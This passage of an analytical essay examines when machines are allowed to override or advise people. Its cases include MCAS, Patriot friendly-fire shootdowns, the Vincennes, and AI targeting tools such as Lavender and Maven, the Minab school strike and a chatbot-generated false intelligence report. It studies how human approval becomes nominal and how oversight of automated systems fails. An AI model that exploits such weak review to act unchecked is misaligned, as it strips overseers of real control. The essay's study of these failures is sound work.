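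The Überlingen collision is a strong argument for having one clear rule, but a weaker one for taking the decision away from people. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if both had ignored it, because the controller had told only the Tupolev to descend. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other did not. When two aircraft each depend on what the other does, one crew's independent judgement can make the other crew's correct response fatal. Auto GCAS has an easier problem because it only has to avoid the ground, not another aircraft that may also change course.

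### The 737 MAX: a machine against its pilots

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the pilots were right to resist the machine. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Boeing's MCAS software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control.

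The pilots could disconnect MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was wrong while they struggled to keep the nose up. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. When they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

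Auto GCAS and MCAS both take control without the pilot's approval, and pilots can disconnect either one, so something else must make one takeover good and the other bad. A needless Auto GCAS activation pulls the aircraft up hard, away from the ground, which is usually survivable, while a needless MCAS activation soon after take-off makes the aircraft dive at the ground. Auto GCAS also makes a single recovery and then stops, but MCAS could start again seconds after each correction, with no limit. The designers of Auto GCAS left a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the model of the recovery, whereas MCAS acted on one sensor without checking it against the other.

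To address these weaknesses, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time they show the nose too high. It can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

The most important difference between Auto GCAS and MCAS is what the pilot could still contribute. Auto GCAS activates only when a person has no time left to do better. MCAS worked for minutes against two alert pilots who could see that the nose had to come up. But an alert person with half a minute to spare can still have worse information than the machine, as happened at Überlingen. A takeover is easiest to justify when the person has too little time or has worse information than the machine, and when a false activation does little damage.

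When pilots are able to judge, a system can take over and still leave them a real veto. *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (AIN, 2026) describes an emergency near Denver in which a twin-engine turboprop lost cabin pressure and Garmin Autoland, a system that can land a light aircraft by itself, engaged automatically. The two pilots put on oxygen masks, stayed conscious, and decided to let the system finish the flight because of the cloud, mountains and ice. If they had passed out, the system would have made the same landing by default. More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, but this is its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), so it has a far smaller record than Auto GCAS.

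## Three mistaken shootdowns by air-defence crews: 1988 and 2003

A needless Auto GCAS takeover puts the pilot through a hard pull-up, but an air-defence crew that fires at the wrong aircraft usually kills everyone on board. That is a strong reason to have a person decide before a missile is fired. In 1988 the crew of an American warship made that decision themselves and shot down an airliner. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was probably shot down after a crew accepted a computer's mistaken warning, and the second because an officer gave an order without realising that it would make the computer fire.

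### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

In July 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was protecting merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that track many aircraft at once. Aegis has a mode in which it fires by itself, but the crew of the Vincennes made every decision to fire.

On the morning of 3 July the captain, William Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats after one of them had fired near his helicopter. Four minutes after he opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes and five seconds later, Rogers decided to fire on it. The main record of what followed the takeoff is the US Department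 of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments from the senior officers who reviewed it.

The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter because of a radio signal. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends an aircraft a query, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Airliners and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. The operator had pointed his query at the airport, and the equipment did not follow the airliner as it flew away. One Mode II answer came back, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground. The operator matched it to the airliner and announced an F-14. The ship never received that answer again, and its main radar system recorded only the airliner's civilian code.

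Two people came close to correcting the mistake. According to *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy by Cox (2018), the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that another officer jumped up and warned of a "possible ComAir", meaning a commercial aircraft, and that Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

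Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would shoot down an F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, as long as the ship warned it first. Less seems to have relied on the ship's own identification, so his approval was not an independent check on whether the aircraft was an F-14.

The crew sent about ten warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using. Nobody answered, but Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar emissions of the kind a fighter would give off. Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing steadily and the ship's radar showed this. He repeated his report and was shouting by the end. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed it on without checking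 the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing everyone on board.

Cox attributes the reported descent to a change of track number, the label that the computer gives each aircraft. Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but by then the computer had changed the airliner's number to 4131, which another American ship was using for it, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, instead blamed the error on stress. He cited two medical officers who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit.

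Both may be right. The track number would explain one wrong answer very well, but it doesn't explain as well why the petty officer kept reporting a descent over several miles, since Crist concluded from the ship's recordings that the petty officer's own console showed the aircraft ascending. A better display might have helped in either case. The large screens that Rogers relied on did not show altitude, so he could learn it only by asking someone or checking a small readout he did not normally use. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a way to mark aircraft on the large screens as ascending or descending.

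Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He had his missile radar lock on to it, which would normally make a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. It gave off no fighter's signals and kept climbing, so Carlson correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, point out that a data link gave the two ships the same information. But Carlson was not in a gun battle, and he tested the identification instead of waiting for the aircraft to disprove it.

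The missiles were formally under approval, because they would not have been fired if Rogers had done nothing. But the crew labelled any aircraft they could not identify "unidentified assumed hostile", and they treated its silence as further evidence of an attack. A pilot who never heard the warnings therefore looked more dangerous as he flew closer. Requiring a person's approval protects people less when that person's advisers must assume the worst about whatever they do not know.

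### The official finding and its critics

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he had, the short time he had to decide, and his belief that the ships were under threat. Crowe acknowledged mistakes on board but found no culpable conduct, and he held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the information he passed on, but the secretary of defense ordered it withdrawn.

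Crowe argued that the errors had not been critical. He said the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and he thought it unlikely that the report of a descent had determined Rogers's decision to fire. Crist thought this report may have been pivotal. Crist's view is more convincing, because Rogers had already held fire once when the evidence was incomplete. If Crowe was right, the case for relying on the captain's approval is even weaker, since correct information would not have saved the airliner.

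The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Bode and Watts write that the Stark's crew had observed the jet for an hour and that the ship's captain chose not to fire. After that attack, the Navy told its captains they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding.

Rogers's critics in the Navy, including captains of other ships in the area, thought he had caused his own emergency by being too aggressive. Cox reports that Rogers had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and that the Navy at first kept this out of the published report. Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. He had also said that the airliner was diving, outside its usual corridor, at more than 500 miles per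 hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Fogarty contradicted all three claims about the airliner.

The critics have a good point that the human decision that mattered was the one to chase the gunboats. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide on the airliner, and during that time he was also directing a battle with a jammed gun. He had much longer to decide whether to chase the gunboats, and that choice left him with so little time and attention for the airliner.

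### Approval and veto in the Patriot system

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and a person must approve each shot by ordering it. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets the set criteria unless a person vetoes the shot. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

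Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system called Safeguard, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The Army had designed Safeguard to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where very high risks were acceptable because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly, so the Army's first instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode.

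This changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts note that a congressional report later put the success rate at under 9%. Hawley recalls that the Army came home very confident in the automatic mode, although crews had reported some near misses with friendly aircraft.

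### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several causes, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that a descending jet could meet them. The battery sent the Tornado an IFF query and got no answer, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. A second kind of query might have worked,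 but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, even if the crew had not identified it themselves. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

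Accounts differ on whether a person approved this shot. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which suggests automatic fire, but the British board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without its full links to headquarters. The board didn't name the firing mode in its published summary, but it stated that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. Hawley, however, attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. A person probably did order the shot that destroyed the Tornado, because the British investigators had the American witness statements and their wording fits human approval better than automatic fire.

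If so, the approval was close to nominal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the officer with authority to fire had only the system's recommendation to go on. That officer was in much the same position as Kakko's person in a box with a yes button and a no button.

### A second look that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, a launch now needed somebody's approval, whereas before it went ahead unless somebody vetoed it.

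On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

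There was no ballistic missile to hit. This type of interceptor steers with its own seeker as it nears its target, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

The order to make the launchers ready meant that a missile would launch, so the director made the final decision without knowing it. The safeguard required a human act before each shot, but that act was an order that could also be understood as only preparing the launchers. A separate command that could only mean "fire" would have avoided the confusion. Semi-automatic mode already had one, but Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles, which was why the batteries were in automatic mode.

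American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that campaign, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Army called this 18% rate of firing on friendly aircraft unacceptable. The rate does not measure the danger to each aircraft, because it leaves out all the friendly flights at which nobody fired. Eleven shots are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Another sign of trouble came between the two losses, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

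### Boredom, drills and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for the Army's air-defence training, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the study that followed.

His diagnosis starts with the job of supervising an automatic system, which leaves a crew little to do for long periods, and people are bad at watching closely when nothing happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what is going on, and by then most of their time may be gone. The crew of the Vincennes had the opposite problem, with too much happening at once. Neither crew could give its full attention to deciding whether to fire.

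The Army made this worse after 1991 by shortening the training of Patriot crews and staffing them with less experienced people. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army judged them ready for combat when they performed the drills correctly. Such drills teach crews to respond quickly to a missile symbol without teaching them to suspect that it might be wrong.

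The crews also trusted the system more than was justified. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this. Hawley quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The crews had been taught this automation bias, which psychologists have also found in experiments, by their employer.

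Finally, the automatic mode gave operators few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for points at which they could intervene. Hawley describes the mode as mostly all or nothing. An operator could halt an engagement but had little influence over the steps that led the computer to it, and someone who has seen only the computer's conclusion has little reason to stop the engagement.

Hawley has a stake in this diagnosis because he had warned the Army about the same problems in a 1992 paper. But the British board reached similar conclusions about training and trust from its own investigation, which makes his account more credible.

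The proposed remedies are less convincing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot move towards having a "man in the loop" and that training include surprises. If a person did approve the shot at the Tornado, having a man in the loop would not have prevented it. Training with false alarms seems more promising, because the crew would at least have practised doubting the computer. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army now taught crews to question the system's classifications but had not made training much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. By then he doubted that anyone knew how to train crews adequately for this job.

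Formal rules did not help much either. American air-defence systems had operated for about twenty years under a requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley complains that officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

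Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed a computer that was wrong, the Vincennes's crew acted against correct data. The air-defence adviser trusted his colleagues and never looked at his console, so some writers' description of the case as one of too little trust in the machine does not fit very well. The case also does not prove that Aegis should have had the decision. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on how people had set it to treat an unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and did not answer.

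### The moral crumple zone

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging in hindsight, expecting the director to see in moments what investigators worked out later. He also noted that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

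The director faced what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure had little control over what happened but takes more of the blame than they deserve, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. This is the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. In the loss of the F/A-18, engineers had built an all-or-nothing mode, the Army had cut training, and commanders had invented a safeguard that depended on an ambiguous order. The director was easy to blame because they were the last person to touch the system.

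Bode and Watts make a related argument about air defence generally. They think the phrase "human error" draws attention away from the design of these systems and that operators are unintentionally set up to fail. One of their examples is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. An Iranian general said that if there had been a mistake, one of his people had made it. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. This case is less clear than the tactical director's, though. The operator reportedly tried to ask superiors for permission, could not get through, and fired anyway, a choice that may deserve blame even if the job was badly designed.

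The person nearest to the failure does not always take the blame. Rogers turned the key himself, but his superiors defended him and later gave him a medal. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who reported on the Tornado, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause and listed several (Caplin, 2004). Organisations evidently have some choice about whom to blame. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same training, information and time could have been expected to do better. The case against the tactical director is weak by that test, while the case against the Vincennes's air-defence adviser is stronger because the adviser only had to look at the console in front of him.

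### Why automatic modes remain

Despite these failures, few specialists want to require human approval for every shot at a missile. Flight 655 approached the Vincennes at five or six nautical miles a minute. A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres per second, about nine times as fast, would cover the last 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. If ten such missiles arrived together and the crew needed ten seconds to check and approve each shot, they could deal with only two, and the other eight would get through.

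*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) warns that operators who only supervise an automated system can lose their skills and their grasp of the situation. It still concludes that modern air defence is too fast and complex to do without automation. In his later report, Hawley defends near-automatic operation for large salvos of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking everything.

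The American response to the loss of the F/A-18 shows that requiring approval for each shot may make a defence too slow. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the particular shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a request. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. The restriction did no harm, but only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to shoot at.

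An automatic mode is therefore easiest to defend as a form of pre-authorisation, with limits strict enough that an aircraft is unlikely to fall within them. A false activation of Patriot can kill people, so the limits must make false activations rare.

Crews could limit automatic mode to ballistic missiles, which fly very differently from aircraft, and use semi-automatic mode for everything else. This limit relies on the computer to classify targets correctly. If it misclassifies a jet as a ballistic missile, it can fire at the jet without a person's approval. The classification is then the last decision before firing, so it needs at least as much protection as the firing button. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the computer fired at a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor then selected a different target. A limit on targets must therefore also restrict what the interceptor may hit after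 launch.

Limits on where and when automatic fire is allowed can help when classification fails. The British board found that the people who planned the Tornado's route home had not properly allowed for the Patriot batteries below. Planners could keep friendly aircraft out of areas where automatic fire is allowed, or allow it only during an attack. A battery that has lost its link to headquarters, or lacks the current IFF codes, could be barred from firing automatically until the problem is fixed. The drawbacks are that aircraft must take longer routes and a surprise attack may arrive while the automatic mode is off.

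The criteria for a threat involve the same kind of trade-off. The British board wanted them much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would probably have spared the Tornado, but would also make the computer more likely to miss a real missile that flew a little slower or came in at an unexpected angle. Commanders can weigh those risks carefully before a battery goes into service, but its crew cannot do so in the minute before it fires.

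## Approving targets proposed by AI in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide because a missile may be on its way. An army bombing a house or a naval base usually has more time, since the people inside are not attacking it at that moment. Yet the officers who approve such strikes may spend less than a minute on each, because software can now propose targets far faster than analysts used to find them. Israel used such software in Gaza from 2023, and the United States used it against Iran in 2026. Both armies maintain that people made the decisions to strike.

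The software sorts through more phone records, satellite images and sensor readings than any staff could read, and lists people or places that may be worth attacking. It does not fire weapons. An officer approves or rejects each entry, but the software has already selected which candidates the officer sees and which facts appear beside them. The officer cannot tell a wrong entry from a right one without opening the data behind it.

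The list also changes the officer's task. The officer starts from a named suspect and has to find a reason to think the software is wrong, whereas an analyst without the list has to find reasons to support a suspicion that a man is a militant.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an account of an Israeli system of that name based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Common Dreams notes that Lavender "marks people", while an older system, the Gospel, proposes buildings to attack. According to Abraham, Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents with data on known militants and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

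Fortune (2024) reports that the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to Abraham's sources, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. In the passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source calls the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and says he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man.

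The same sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, a figure that Abraham traces to a manual check of several hundred of its choices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples: a man with the same name as a Hamas member, and somebody who had inherited a militant's phone. Checking the target's sex would catch the second error only if a woman had inherited the phone, and it would almost never catch the first. So this check must have caught very few of the errors, however conscientious the officer was.

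The army disputed this account, telling the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure early in the war. Their disagreement about the software is partly about words, since using a database to score people by their resemblance to militants is a large part of identifying them. The officers' account of the review is specific and reflects badly on them, which is a reason to believe that some reviews were this short. But six people's accounts cannot establish how common such reviews were, and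 the army has published no records that would. The 10% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the sample was small and the army's own staff decided what counted as an error.

Abraham reports that officers could attack a junior militant at home even if they expected 15 or 20 civilians to die with him. The army denied having such a policy. If Abraham is right, people rather than Lavender chose to accept those deaths, and many of the civilians would have died even if Lavender's list had contained no errors. Lavender extended that choice to thousands of homes. An intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation said the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes.

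### How long a reviewer can spend on each target

The time available for each target is the number of reviewers, times the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 suspects Lavender listed in about 206 hours. Suppose an army has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day. At that pace, they would finish the list in a little over 10 hours. If they spent half an hour on each person, they would need 77 days.

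American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If the same 20 imaginary reviewers had to clear the first day's targets that day, they would have 14.4 minutes for each one, or 7.2 if two people had to review every target. Spending an hour on each target would require 83 reviewers. At the month's average of about 430 targets a day, the 20 reviewers would have 33 minutes for each one.

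Those figures understate how long an army can spend reviewing a building, because a building doesn't move and can be reviewed before a war. If the 20 reviewers had started a month before the war, they could have spent more than seven hours on each of the first 1,000 targets. A shortage of time to review a naval base is therefore largely the result of planning. An early review is less useful for a man who moves from house to house or a missile launcher on a truck, because it soon goes out of date.

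### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The United States, the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, has not formally accepted responsibility. However, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands its forces in the region, conceded in May that the military's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

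The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, traces the error to old data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that label to create the coordinates. The building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures showed blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. With a recent picture, an analyst could probably have seen within a few minutes that the building was no longer a barracks.

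The military's software had warned that its information was old. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026), Cohen cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

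If those anonymous sources are right, the commanders accepted the computer's label for the building but overrode its warning that the label might be out of date, so Minab was not a simple case of automation bias. They had enough information to doubt the target and, since the building had been there for years, they could have found the time to check it.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. The American and Israeli militaries were both using Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Maven draws on satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven to pick out points of interest but does not directly create targets. Investigators looked into whether such software had caused the mistake, but officials told the New York Times that this was unlikely and that the cause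 was probably ordinary human error.

Those officials had an interest in defending a system that their forces were still using, and the full findings remain secret. But the public evidence supports them on the narrow point, because a wrong label in an old database would have misled a human planner too. The broader suspicion is that Maven let commanders assemble so many targets that nobody rechecked this one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, relays a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled the barrage of 1,000 strikes in which the school was hit, which makes the suspicion plausible. Confirming it would require knowing how many targets planners had prepared without Maven and how many of those they had rechecked.

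The legal findings do not depend on what the software did. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), regards the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

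In the spring of 2026, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The warning was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article published in September and based on four anonymous sources.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military and, according to one source, "almost started a war". Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing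 to board when officials looked into the underlying intelligence and called off the operation to intercept the ship.

AI's role is clearer here than at Minab because the sources say directly that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. But CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Nobody has published the analyst's instructions to the chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether more careful instructions would have prevented the error.

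Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. It is less true of the officers who planned the boarding, since they seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI had been involved. They trusted a familiar format and, presumably, the colleague behind it. A warning about automation bias would not have helped people who did not know they were reading a machine's conclusion, but a label disclosing the use of AI might have, especially if it had listed the sources for each claim.

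The officials who stopped the operation examined the evidence behind the conclusion, which Lavender's reviewers reportedly did not have to do. They also had longer to do it, because a boarding party takes time to assemble. Even so, they found the error only just before the planned operation, so their review cannot be considered a reliable safeguard.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

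It is hard to tell from a war how much the software changes officers' decisions, because nobody knows what the same officers would have decided without it. Researchers can measure the effect of a machine's advice by giving it to some people but not others and comparing their choices.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated security task that involved identifying aircraft. Some participants received advice from either an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

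This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign them to training, so people with a little knowledge may have differed from the others in other ways. Their participants were also members of the public, not trained targeting officers.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, tested a choice closer to the one Lavender's reviewers faced. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures labeled as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its label, and they had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Accuracy fell from about 70% for their first answers to about 50%, the level expected from guessing,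 for their final answers.

Part of this may have been reasonable. A person who is unsure what they saw, and who assumes that the robot saw it better, should give its opinion some weight. The participants could not look again at the mark on the picture, and they could not know that the robot's advice was random. An officer who has 20 seconds and no access to the raw intelligence is in a similar position. Access to the evidence and a record of how often the machine is wrong would help both the participants and the officer more than a reminder to be sceptical.

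Neither experiment provides an error rate for a real war. Professional analysts might resist bad advice better than volunteers do, or they might defer more after watching a system be right for months. If a system is right nine times in ten, an officer who approves every target it proposes will be right just as often, and may never learn which strikes were mistakes.

### Whether better procedure can restore a real review

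People made the same kind of error long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA, relying on outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

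The software should therefore be compared with what people would have done without it, on both the error rate and the number of strikes. Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets and 10 are wrong, while analysts using AI propose 1,000 and 50 are wrong. If every target is struck, the software halves the error rate but leads to five times as many wrong strikes. A commander could defend the extra strikes if they shortened the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that the war with Iran had not proved them right.

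There is little evidence from the field that AI has made targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that the software, Maven, had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so Maven may not have caused the rise. The finding still counts against the assumption that more data alone will protect civilians.

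A better procedure has a good chance of helping, because several of the failures were procedural. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the program would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may be biased, since some of them had worked on it, but the program did call for checking for civilians, which nobody did properly at Minab.

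The Army's treatment of Patriot after 2003 shows that a military can choose to slow a system down. Crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, though they still typically use automatic mode for ballistic missiles, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Army accepted a slower response where mistakes were most likely to kill its own side. A targeting staff could similarly reserve quick approvals for recently verified military sites and require a full review of anything near a school.

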